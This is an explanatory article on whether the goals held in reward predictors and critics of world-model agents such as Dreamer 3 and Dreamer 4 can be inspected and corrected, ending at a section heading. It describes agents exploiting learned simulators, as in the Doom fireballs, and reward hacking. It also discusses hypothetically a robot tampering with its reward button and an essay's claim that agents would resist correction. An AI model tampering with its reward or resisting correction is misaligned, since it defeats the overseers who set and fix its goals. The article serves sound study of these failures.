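# Learned reward predictors and critics in world-model agents: can their goals be inspected and corrected?

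## Reward predictors, critics and world models: the parts and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical signal, called the reward. Some agents also learn a model of the world and use it to simulate courses of action. Many designs use two separate networks to score the simulated futures. One predicts reward, and the other, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. If such an agent has an identifiable goal, these networks are the obvious place to look for it. The question is whether people can read the goal there and correct it, or whether a separate scoring component mostly gives the agent something to exploit.

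In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. According to Wang's review of the paper, they also claimed that powerful reinforcement-learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence. Others dispute the hypothesis, as the title of one published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, shows. But if people do build general agents by maximising reward, it matters where the resulting goal ends up, because an engineer would have to look there to check or change it.

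### Reward, return and value

At each time step $t$, an agent receives a state $s_t$, which describes its situation, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state. The agent chooses using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Designers pick the reward to fit the task. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, and a robot in a maze might get −1 per step until it is out, so that a faster exit gives a higher total reward.

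The agent's objective is the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses $\gamma = 0.997$ for the third version of the Dreamer agent. With that setting, the same delay reduces the weight by only 3 per cent.

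The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows policy $\pi$ from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

Reward and value can differ. A delivery robot gets no reward for reaching a charging dock, but the dock has a high value because a charged robot goes on to make deliveries. Value also depends on the agent's policy, so the same dock has a low value for a robot that will crash after leaving it. Anyone inferring goals from a critic therefore has to consider that a low value can mean either that a state is bad or that this particular agent behaves badly from it.

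### Reward function, reward predictor, critic

People often run three things together under the word "reward".

The reward function is the rule or signal, outside the learned networks, that determines how much reward the agent actually receives. For the delivery robot, an office computer might credit 10 points when a customer signs. Reinforcement-learning theory counts this rule as part of the environment, even when the circuit that computes it sits inside the robot's casing, because the theory treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent. This convention does not prevent a real robot from reaching the circuit.

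The reward predictor (also "reward head") is a learned network that estimates the immediate reward of a real or imagined state. An agent that imagines futures needs one because it cannot query the real reward function about hypothetical states. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* stresses that the agent can learn about that function only by observing it in action. During training, the network outputs a number for a recorded situation, and the learning algorithm compares that number with the reward the agent received there.

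The critic is a learned estimate of the value function, which is harder to learn than the reward. Training usually moves the critic's estimate for one state toward the next reward plus its own discounted estimate for the following state. Part of the training target is therefore the critic's own output, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead up to it. Checking a critic also takes longer than checking a reward predictor, because the critic estimates all future rewards, with discounting, under a policy that may be changing.

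The essay gives a reason to keep the reward predictor, even though the critic might seem to make it redundant. If the value drops sharply in the middle of an imagined run, an agent with only a critic cannot tell whether it has just collected an expected reward, so that less remains to come, or whether the critic's estimates are inconsistent.

### World models and two ways to use them

A world model is a learned network that predicts what follows from an action. It usually works on a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation, rather than on raw camera images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), who introduced the first Dreamer in *Dream to Control*, point out that latent states take so little memory that an agent can imagine thousands of trajectories in parallel. Terminology varies, and PyTorch's software guide *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* counts the reward predictor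 as part of the world model. For questions about goals, it is better to name the two separately, because an agent can correctly predict where an action leads but misjudge how good that outcome is.

One way to use the model is decision-time planning. Before acting, the agent imagines various action sequences from its current state, scores each and chooses the best, typically carrying out only the first action before planning again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, as notable examples.

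The alternative is imagination training, which researchers usually class as "background planning". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes background planning as interaction with a world model during training, to learn a better policy or value function. The agent generates imagined rollouts, and a learning algorithm uses their scores to adjust the actor, the network that maps a state to an action. When the agent acts, it uses the actor's output without any search.

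Dreamer does imagination training. Its reward predictor and critic shape the actor during training but are not used directly to choose actions afterwards. Hafner and colleagues write that in the real environment their agent samples actions from the actor network "without lookahead planning". PyTorch's recipe for running the agent in a real environment supports this, since it connects the encoder, a state estimator and the actor but leaves out the reward predictor and the critic.

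*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes decision-time planning as flexible because engineers can train the world model on data without rewards, then use it to optimise any reward function. This flexibility is directly relevant to correcting an agent's goals. Planning is much slower than using a trained actor, but the actor has to be retrained to change what it pursues.

Either way, the agent can imagine only a limited number of steps, and the critic estimates the return beyond them. The 2023 Dreamer imagines 16 steps ahead. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.997$ earned the same reward at every step for ever, about 95 per cent of its discounted return would lie beyond step 16, so an agent that ignored later rewards would be very short-sighted. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues found that learning a value estimate for the time after the horizon made Dreamer's performance less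 sensitive to the length of the horizon.

### A delivery robot and two routes

Consider a delivery robot that plans at decision time. It has a parcel to deliver and imagines two routes, one along an indoor corridor and one across a courtyard. It looks three steps ahead, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and scores each route by adding up the predicted rewards and then the critic's estimate for the state in which the imagined run ends:

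$$\text{score} = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \gamma^2 \hat r_3 + \gamma^3 \hat v(s_3)$$

Every step uses one point of battery charge, and two of the courtyard steps use an extra point each because of the cobbles. The corridor ends at a lift close to the customer, and the courtyard ends at a gate a little further away.

| | Corridor | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −2, −2 |
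| Their discounted sum | −2.71 | −4.42 |
| Critic's estimate at the end | 10 | 8 |
| The same, times 0.9³ | 7.29 | 5.83 |
| Score | 4.58 | 1.41 |

The robot correctly takes the corridor. Now suppose that all its experience of the gate comes from summer, when the gate stood open all day. It is January, and the porter locks the gate at dusk, so the robot will have to wait for him. The correct value is still 8, but a locked gate in the dark is out-of-distribution for the critic (unlike its training data), and the critic estimates 13. This raises the courtyard's score to 5.06, so the robot takes the courtyard instead. The world model correctly predicted where the route led, and the reward predictor was right about all three steps, so the critic's error alone changed the robot's choice. Any estimate above about 12.35 would have had the same effect.

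An engineer can quickly repair a robot like this by correcting the estimate from 13 to 8. The robot then chooses the corridor at its next decision.

A robot built like Dreamer could make the same mistake for a different reason. During training, imagined runs that ended at the gate would have scored too high, and the learning algorithm would have adjusted the actor towards the courtyard. Correcting the critic afterwards would not change the robot's behaviour by itself, because the actor chooses actions without using the critic. The actor would need further training, in which the new scores would gradually shift it back towards the corridor. Dreamer's networks normally keep learning while the agent collects experience, so this can happen during ordinary operation, but a robot shipped with a frozen actor would keep crossing the courtyard even if its critic were corrected.

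### The hope and the two worries

A separate value component is attractive because people can locate it. In the kind of agent that *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes, the programmers write the world model and the value function into the source code as separate items, so they know where each is stored in memory even if nobody can interpret the contents. An agent trained by reward without such parts may also plan and have a goal, but nobody assigned that goal a known location.

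An engineer can read, test and replace a component if she knows where it is. She could give the delivery robot's reward predictor an imagined state in which the parcel arrives on time but the robot has knocked over a pedestrian, and check the predicted reward without putting anyone at risk. If the reward is too high, she could retrain or replace the predictor and leave the robot's knowledge of streets and doors unchanged. It is unclear how well this would work on a large network. The same essay warns that the learned desires of such an agent may grow into a complicated mess, and an engineer could know where those desires are stored without understanding them.

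A planner that picks the route with the highest score may pick one that the reward predictor or critic has overrated. Suppose that each imagined route has an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in a state that the critic overrates badly enough to win the comparison. The chance that at least one route does so is just under 10 per cent with two routes and over 99 per cent with a hundred. A critic that is accurate on 95 states out of 100 would pass many tests, but a planner that compares enough routes will still act on the critic's errors. Imagination training has a similar effect more slowly, because the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the actor towards whatever scores well.

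The other worry is that an agent that has come to value reward itself, in addition to the deliveries people reward it for, has a motive to seize whatever produces the reward. Agents with almost any goal would have a related motive to resist correction, because they are less likely to achieve a goal if someone edits it. The essay argues that such agents would, by default, sabotage the process that updates their desires.

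### Three ways to go wrong

Model exploitation means finding behaviour that scores well in the learned world model but badly in the real environment. For example, if the robot has never touched a glass door, its world model may predict that it can roll through one. The imagined shortcut brings the parcel to the customer in two steps. The reward predictor and the critic correctly give that imagined outcome a high score, but the real robot hits the glass when it tries the shortcut.

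In critic exploitation, the agent finds states or plans that the critic or reward predictor wrongly rates high. In the courtyard gate example, the robot reaches exactly the place it expected to reach, but that place is worth less than estimated.

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. Suppose a dispatcher rewards the robot by pressing a button on a remote control. The robot would be tampering with its reward if it took the remote from her and held the button down.

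Tampering differs from both kinds of exploitation because further experience does not correct it. A robot that hits a glass door, or waits an hour at a locked gate, collects less reward than it predicted, and if it is still learning, that shortfall is the data it needs to correct its networks. A robot that holds down the button gets all the reward it predicted, so more data would only confirm its plan. An engineer who checked the predictions against the rewards received would find them accurate.

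*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* says the robot might or might not want to get the remote, but even so advises against controlling a robot with a reward button. Much depends on what the reward predictor has learned to respond to. In training, parcel deliveries and button presses always occurred together, so a predictor that tracks parcels would fit the data as well as one that tracks button presses. Their predictions would differ only once the robot could reach the remote.

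## Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4: where the goal is stored

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and his co-authors have developed since 2019. Each generation learns a world model and trains an actor on imagined rollouts. The first handled only continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second, which reached human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, which tackled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Dreamer 4 followed in September 2025. An engineer can easily find the reward head and the critic in both Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, but the goal is harder to find because training copies it from one network into the next.

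### Dreamer 3, step by step

Dreamer 3 stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains all its networks on that buffer while it keeps acting. At each time step, an encoder turns the camera image $x_t$ into a discrete code $z_t$, and a recurrent network updates a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, code and action. The pair $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$ is the latent state. Another network, the dynamics predictor, learns to guess $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so the agent can predict the next latent state without a new image.

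The reward head takes the latent state and predicts the reward $r_t$. The continuation head predicts a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. A decoder reconstructs the image, which forces the latent state to keep visual detail. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This suggests that what the agent learns about its world depends fairly little on the particular rewards it received, so it may be possible to change the goal and keep the knowledge.

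The agent starts imagining from a latent state in the replay buffer. It then samples an action from the actor and predicts the next latent state, repeating this up to the 16-step horizon. The two heads predict a reward and a continuation flag for each step. The critic learns to predict the return from every imagined state.

The actor learns from the advantage, which is the estimated return after an action minus the return the critic expected. Its training loss is

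$$-\sum_t \frac{R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)} \, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

plus a small term that rewards randomness and so keeps the actor exploring. Here $v$ is the critic's estimate, $R^\lambda_t$ is the return estimate defined below, and $\theta$ stands for the actor's weights. Minimising the loss makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. $S$ is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Dividing by it lets the same settings work for a game that pays thousands of points and a game that pays ten.

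### The critic's training target

The algorithm computes the return estimate, the $\lambda$-return, backwards from the end of the imagined rollout:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \big( (1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1} \big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v(s_T)$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, each target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic's estimate for the next state. At 1, the target adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic only for the final state. For Dreamer 2, Hafner and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which gives most of the weight to long stretches of predicted reward. In the 2025 journal version of the Dreamer 3 paper, the formula has the current state's value in place of $v(s_{t+1})$. The first version of the paper has the next state's value, as do *R2-Dreamer* (2026), a variant that keeps Dreamer 3's actor and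 critic, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The critic outputs probabilities over a row of bins, each representing a possible return. The value $v$ is the average of the bins, weighted by probability. The bins run from about −485 million to +485 million and are closer together near zero. A target $x$ usually falls between two bins $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$, and the algorithm splits it between them, with a weight of $(x - b_k)/(b_{k+1} - b_k)$ on the upper one. With 255 bins, the number in the first version of the paper, two neighbouring bins are at about 3.13 and 3.83, so a target of 3.6 puts a weight of about 0.33 on the lower bin and 0.67 on the upper. The critic learns to match these weights, so a very large return does not cause a very large change to the network. The reward head uses the same encoding.

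The bins are better for inspection than a single number because an engineer can see whether an estimate of 5 means a fairly certain 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10. They still show only part of the uncertainty, because the training targets use the critic's averages for later states and omit the spread around those averages.

### A false reward in a three-step rollout

Suppose the delivery robot trains in Dreamer's way, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. It imagines carrying a parcel down a corridor for three steps without delivering it, so the correct reward is 0 each time, and the episode continues throughout. The critic estimates 3.3, 3.6, 4 and 4 for the four states $s_1$ to $s_4$. The targets, from the last state back, are

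$$\begin{aligned} R_4 &= 4 \\ R_3 &= 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4) = 3.6 \\ R_2 &= 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 3.6) = 3.42 \\ R_1 &= 0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 3.6 + 0.5 \times 3.42) \approx 3.16 \end{aligned}$$

Now suppose the rollout is the same, except that the reward head wrongly scores a box beside the customer's door as a delivered parcel and predicts a reward of 1 at the third step.

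| State | Critic's estimate | Target, correct reward | Target, false reward | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 3.30 | 3.16 | 3.36 | 0.20 |
| $s_2$ | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.87 | 0.45 |
| $s_3$ | 4.00 | 3.60 | 4.60 | 1.00 |

The increase is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda = 0.45$ with each step back. With the more realistic settings $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the factor is 0.947, so a false point at the end of a 16-state rollout adds almost half a point to the first target.

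The error grows as the critic learns, because its estimates for $s_2$ and $s_3$ rise towards the inflated targets and are used to compute the targets for earlier states. If the critic fully learns the error, the false point will add 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to the three targets, exactly as a real reward would.

With the correct reward, the three advantages are −0.14, −0.18 and −0.40, so training makes the actor less likely to take these actions. The false reward changes the advantages to +0.06, +0.27 and +0.60, so training makes the actor more likely to take them.

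Dreamer 3 has a remedy because the robot keeps acting in the real building. When it goes to the box and receives no reward, that experience enters the replay buffer and the reward head trains on it. The 2025 version also trains the critic on replayed experience, using the recorded rewards, with 0.3 times the weight given to imagined data. Hafner and colleagues added this to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

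### What Dreamer 4 changes

Dreamer 4 learns from recordings alone, without acting in its environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) chose this approach because, they argue, a partly trained robot is often unsafe to run. Their data are 2,541 hours of recordings of the video game Minecraft, which contractors played for OpenAI, including every mouse and keyboard action.

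Training has three phases. In the first, the researchers train two networks with a total of two billion parameters. One compresses video frames, and the other, a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models), predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.

In the second phase, the researchers add an "agent token" to the transformer's input at each time step. The token specifies one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stone pickaxe. Small networks called heads take the transformer's output for this token as input. The policy head learns to predict what the human player did next (behaviour cloning), and the reward head learns to predict whether the player has just completed the specified task. These rewards are either 0 or 1 and come from event annotations in the recordings.

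The researchers then freeze the transformer, add a value head (Dreamer 4's critic) and train the policy head by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The rollouts start from recorded situations, the reward head supplies every reward, and the value head learns from $\lambda$-returns as before. Training the whole transformer in this phase improved performance slightly more but took more compute.

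In the example of the box by the door, experience in the real building eventually corrected Dreamer 3. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction in its third phase. If the reward head wrongly predicts reward for an imagined event, the policy learns to bring that event about, and no real experience contradicts the prediction until someone runs the finished agent.

The task labels also change where to look for the agent's goal. One set of heads holds 20 small goals, but no label covers the whole task of starting with nothing and getting a diamond. For the whole task, the researchers wrote a list of 25 prompts, each with a count. It begins with ten logs and twenty planks, continues through three pickaxes and a furnace, and ends with mining diamonds. This list, which anyone can read, contains the knowledge that logs are a step towards diamonds.

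### The Minecraft results

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item. Gemma 3, in the second row, is a vision-language model from Google.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
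| Cloning, from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 (the previous agent plus imagination training) | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The two bottom rows isolate the effect of imagination training. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, and in successful episodes it cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The evidence for diamonds is weaker, since the agent found them in only seven episodes (0.7 per cent), against none for cloning. This result is not directly comparable with Dreamer 3's, where all ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 3 practised in the game itself, received a list of its inventory and could craft items with abstract commands, while Dreamer 4 had only the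 screen, the mouse and the keyboard.

These results make severe exploitation of the learned reward unlikely. The policy was trained against that reward inside a learned world, but it was tested in the real game. A policy that had mainly learned to trigger false rewards should have done worse there than the cloned policy it started from. The trained policy did much better than the cloned one on the hard items and about the same on the easy ones (99.1 per cent against 99.6 for logs). The agent could still have spent some of its time on worthless behaviour while improving overall.

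### Design choices that limit exploitation

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the data in imagination training follow the current policy, so errors compound along whatever paths the policy takes. At worst, the world model is exploitable, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines as one policy scoring higher than another in the world model but lower in the real environment. Several of Dreamer 4's design choices make this less likely, including some made for other reasons.

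Two of them are in the policy's training loss, which Hafner and colleagues build from three averages:

$$\text{loss} = 0.5\,L_{-} - 0.5\,L_{+} + 0.3\,D$$

$L_{+}$ is the average log-probability of the policy's actions in imagined states where the advantage was zero or positive, and $L_{-}$ is the same average for states where the advantage was negative. Minimising the loss makes the first group of actions more likely and the second group less likely. $D$ is the average KL divergence between the new policy and the cloned one.

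The last term penalizes the new policy for departing from the cloned policy, of which the researchers keep a frozen copy. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the new policy always takes an action that the cloned policy would take half the time, the penalty in that state is about 0.2. If the cloned policy would take it once in a hundred times, the penalty is about 1.4. The policy therefore tends to stay with what human players do, where the reward head and the world model have had real examples to learn from.

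The other two terms use only the sign of the advantage. An imagined gain of a thousand false points changes the policy no more than a small gain does, which limits the damage from a single wild prediction. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule for a different reason, to give tasks with different reward scales equal attention. The rule makes small errors more harmful. In the corridor example, the false reward left the first action with an advantage of +0.06. Dreamer 3's loss would give that action very little weight, but the sign rule gives it as much weight as an action with an advantage of 6.

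A third precaution, meant "to avoid optimistic generations", is to compute the world model's prediction loss on only half of the sequences in the second and third phases. That half is a uniform sample of the recordings, while in the other half the player always completes one of the tasks. Suppose that players who dig in a certain kind of cave find a diamond 2 per cent of the time. If the loss used both halves, about 51 per cent of such sequences would contain a diamond, and the model would learn to predict one about half the time. The reward head still learns from both halves, where success is far more common than in ordinary play, and this could make it predict too much reward in doubtful cases.

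The fourth choice restricts the transformer so that information can flow from the image and action tokens to the agent tokens, but not back. Without this restriction, the world model could learn that recordings labeled "mine diamond" tend to end with a diamond, and then imagine diamonds because of the label, whatever the agent did. With the restriction, the task can influence the imagined future only through the policy's actions.

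It is unclear how much each of these choices contributes. The compared agents differ in their data, starting network, use of task labels and imagination training, and none of them is Dreamer 4 with only one safeguard removed.

Newer work on other agents suggests that such measures matter. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy that learned a ten-hero battle game in long imagined matches. When trained only in the learned world, the policy won no real games. It began to win about a third of its real games on one side of the map after the researchers made episodes long, added a reward for winning and reduced the reward for experience, which was too high in the learned world. They also used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its best earlier version, much as in Dreamer 4, and retrained the world model on the policy's latest real games. An agent that learns only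 from recordings cannot retrain its world model this way.

*Dream to Remember* (2026), on robot policies, prevents a policy from collecting more reward after it has finished a task. A frozen classifier judges whether an imagined state completes the task, and the rollout stops once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90. The researchers did not train a reward classifier for a second world model, because they judged that model too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it.

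### What an engineer can read

The reward head is the easiest component to inspect, because a decoder can turn the imagined states that the head scores into pictures. An engineer could collect the thousand imagined states with the highest predicted reward and look at them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap show decoded imagined practice runs on the web page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, and claim that the reward model accurately identifies success even in imagined scenarios. The page gives examples but no error rate.

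Some of these pictures will be hard to judge. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside the learned Minecraft, who completed 14 of 16 tasks. But items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and several of the 20 rewards are for crafting an item. If the reward head predicts a reward for an iron pickaxe that briefly appears in the inventory, either the reward head or the world model could be at fault.

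A low score can also mislead. *DreamSmooth* (2023) examined Dreamer 3 in Crafter, a survival game with sparse rewards for 22 achievements, and found that its reward head failed to predict most of those rewards at the moment they arrived. Training the reward head on rewards spread over neighbouring time steps improved its predictions for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. Someone who used the original reward head to list the agent's goals would have left out most of what the environment rewarded.

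She should also inspect the continuation head, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't predict rewards. A predicted continuation flag of 0 removes all later terms from the $\lambda$-return. If an agent loses a point at every step and the continuation head wrongly marks a state as the end of the episode, the return for reaching that state will omit the later losses, and training will steer the actor towards it. The actor's learned goal therefore depends on the reward head, the continuation head and the discount factor.

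The critic is much harder to interpret. It estimates returns "under the current actor behaviour", as Hafner and colleagues put it, so its estimate mixes the goal (what the reward head scores highly), the agent's beliefs (what the world model predicts) and its habits (what the actor usually does). Suppose a diamond is worth 1 and lies ten steps away, with $\gamma = 0.997$. If the actor reaches it nine times out of ten, the correct value is about 0.87. If the actor usually falls into lava on the way and succeeds one time in ten, the value is about 0.10. The two agents have identical reward heads, and in that sense want the diamond equally, but one critic's estimate is nine times the other's. To find out whether a low estimate comes from the goal or from the habits, an engineer would need to run the world model forward from that state with a different actor and see whether the predicted return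 improved.

### What an engineer can change

The points that follow are derivations from the published algorithms and not experimental findings.

If the actor is frozen, correcting the critic or the reward head does not change what the agent does. Dreamer 3 samples $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ using only the weights of the encoder, the recurrent network and the actor. If an engineer edits the reward head so that it predicts a reward of −1 for diamonds, the agent will keep digging for them. The same holds for Dreamer 4's policy head, as long as the engineer doesn't change the transformer. In effect, the actor stores its own copy of the goal as habits that scored well in the past.

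The actor's training loss depends on the reward head and the critic through $R^\lambda_t$ and $v(s_t)$, so an edit to either can take effect if training continues. But further training can also undo the edit. If the engineer changes only the critic, its next targets will still contain the old predicted rewards, and its estimates will drift back. In Dreamer 3, an edit to the reward head will fade too, because that head keeps training on the rewards in the replay buffer. To prevent this, the engineer would have to freeze the edited head or relabel the stored rewards. Relabelling is safer because the 2025 version also trains the critic directly on the stored rewards, so the old rewards would still influence the critic if she only froze the head.

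Dreamer 4 is more convenient here because its third phase updates only the policy and value heads. Edits to the reward head are preserved, and the engineer can repeat that phase without changing the transformer or letting the agent act in the environment. However, the penalty for departing from the cloned policy pulls the new policy towards what the human players did, even when the edited reward head gives higher rewards for other behaviour. If the players did what the engineer wants to stop, she would need to weaken the penalty or clone a different policy first.

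Even with the right reward in place, the actor may be slow to find the new behaviour. Imagined rollouts follow the current actor, so a new reward affects training only if that actor sometimes reaches it. Dreamer 3 mixes 1 per cent of uniformly random choice into the actor's output, so with ten possible actions, each has a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. If a new goal required three specific actions that the old actor had learned to avoid, the actor could reach it as rarely as once in a billion attempts. Starting the rollouts from recorded situations close to the new goal would help, if the recordings contain any.

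An operator can change Dreamer 4's goal immediately, because the policy takes the task label as an input. She can switch the agent from mining iron to mining coal by changing the label, or rewrite the list of 25 prompts to end at the stone pickaxe. She can choose only among the 20 goals that the policy has already learned. If it learned one of them from a faulty reward, its behavior for that goal will still reflect the fault.

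## World Models (2018): exploiting a learned simulator, and how general the problem is

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that was trained inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom and found a way to survive there that could not work in the real game. The paper also offers a partial remedy. A theorem from 2026 implies that almost every imperfect world model allows a similar exploit, but not that a learning agent will find it or that it will do much harm.

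### An agent trained in a simulated Doom

In the task, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A recurrent network takes those numbers, the agent's action and its own memory, and predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player has died. The controller, a single linear layer with 1,088 weights, chooses actions based on the compressed frame and the recurrent network's memory.

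The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained the vision and recurrent networks on them. They then gave the recurrent network the same software interface as the game and trained the controller entirely inside that simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, the algorithm tested 64 controllers for 16 episodes each and shifted its search towards the weights of those that survived longest.

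Like Dreamer, this agent acts without search after training. It has no critic or reward head, because its score is one point for each step until the simulated player dies. This makes its goal easier to read than most agents' goals. The only learned part of the score is the prediction of death, which serves the same purpose as Dreamer's continuation head.

### Monsters that stopped firing

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that, in some episodes, the simulated monsters never fired. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, though neither trick works in the real game.

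Ha and Schmidhuber give two explanations. First, the recurrent network predicts badly in situations unlike its training data, and a controller trained to maximize its score can end up in those situations. The training data came from random players, who survive only about 210 steps on average, so it contained little of what a skilled player would see. Second, the controller had access to the recurrent network's memory, which holds everything the simulator keeps track of. A human player would have a similar advantage if she could see the game engine's internal variables and learn which movements change them.

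### Adding randomness to the simulator

The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over the next frame, and the simulator draws from it at random. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing. Raising a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, makes the draw more random by giving unlikely outcomes more weight.

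Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread across episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
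| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the simulator did not fire whatever the controller did, because sampling never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost any controller would get a near-perfect score there, so training could not distinguish good controllers from bad ones, and the resulting controller did no better than random play in the real game. This row shows a useless simulator more than it shows exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because they depended on how the controller moved.

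Higher temperatures bring the fireballs back and make them less predictable. A trick that relies on steering the simulator's memory through a precise series of states then works less reliably, while ordinary dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the simulator and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

The randomness also made the simulator less realistic. Fireballs moved erratically, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason, so training could penalise good moves. At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753, although it varied less between episodes.

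Finding the best temperature also required running episodes in the real game. The simulated score fell with every increase in temperature, so anyone who chose by that score would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game, instead of 1.15, the best. Running real episodes is easy in a video game but could be dangerous with a robot.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a precise definition. Let $T$ be the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and let $\hat T$ be the learned one. $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under $T$. The two models are exploitable if the set of available policies contains a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

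$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

$\pi$ is better in reality, but $\pi'$ scores higher in the model. In Doom, $\pi$ might be a controller that dodges fireballs and $\pi'$ one that makes them vanish. Both inequalities use the same reward function.

The definition follows the one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They hold the world fixed and compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent optimises. The two rewards are hackable if some policy is better than another under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

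Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers, so it is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

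That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. When the robot had to choose fixed sets of rooms, cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen had the same true value. If it instead always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic one day in ten, it is worth more to the owner than a robot that cleans only the attic (1.1 against 1), but it scores less on the proxy (0.1 against 1).

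### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

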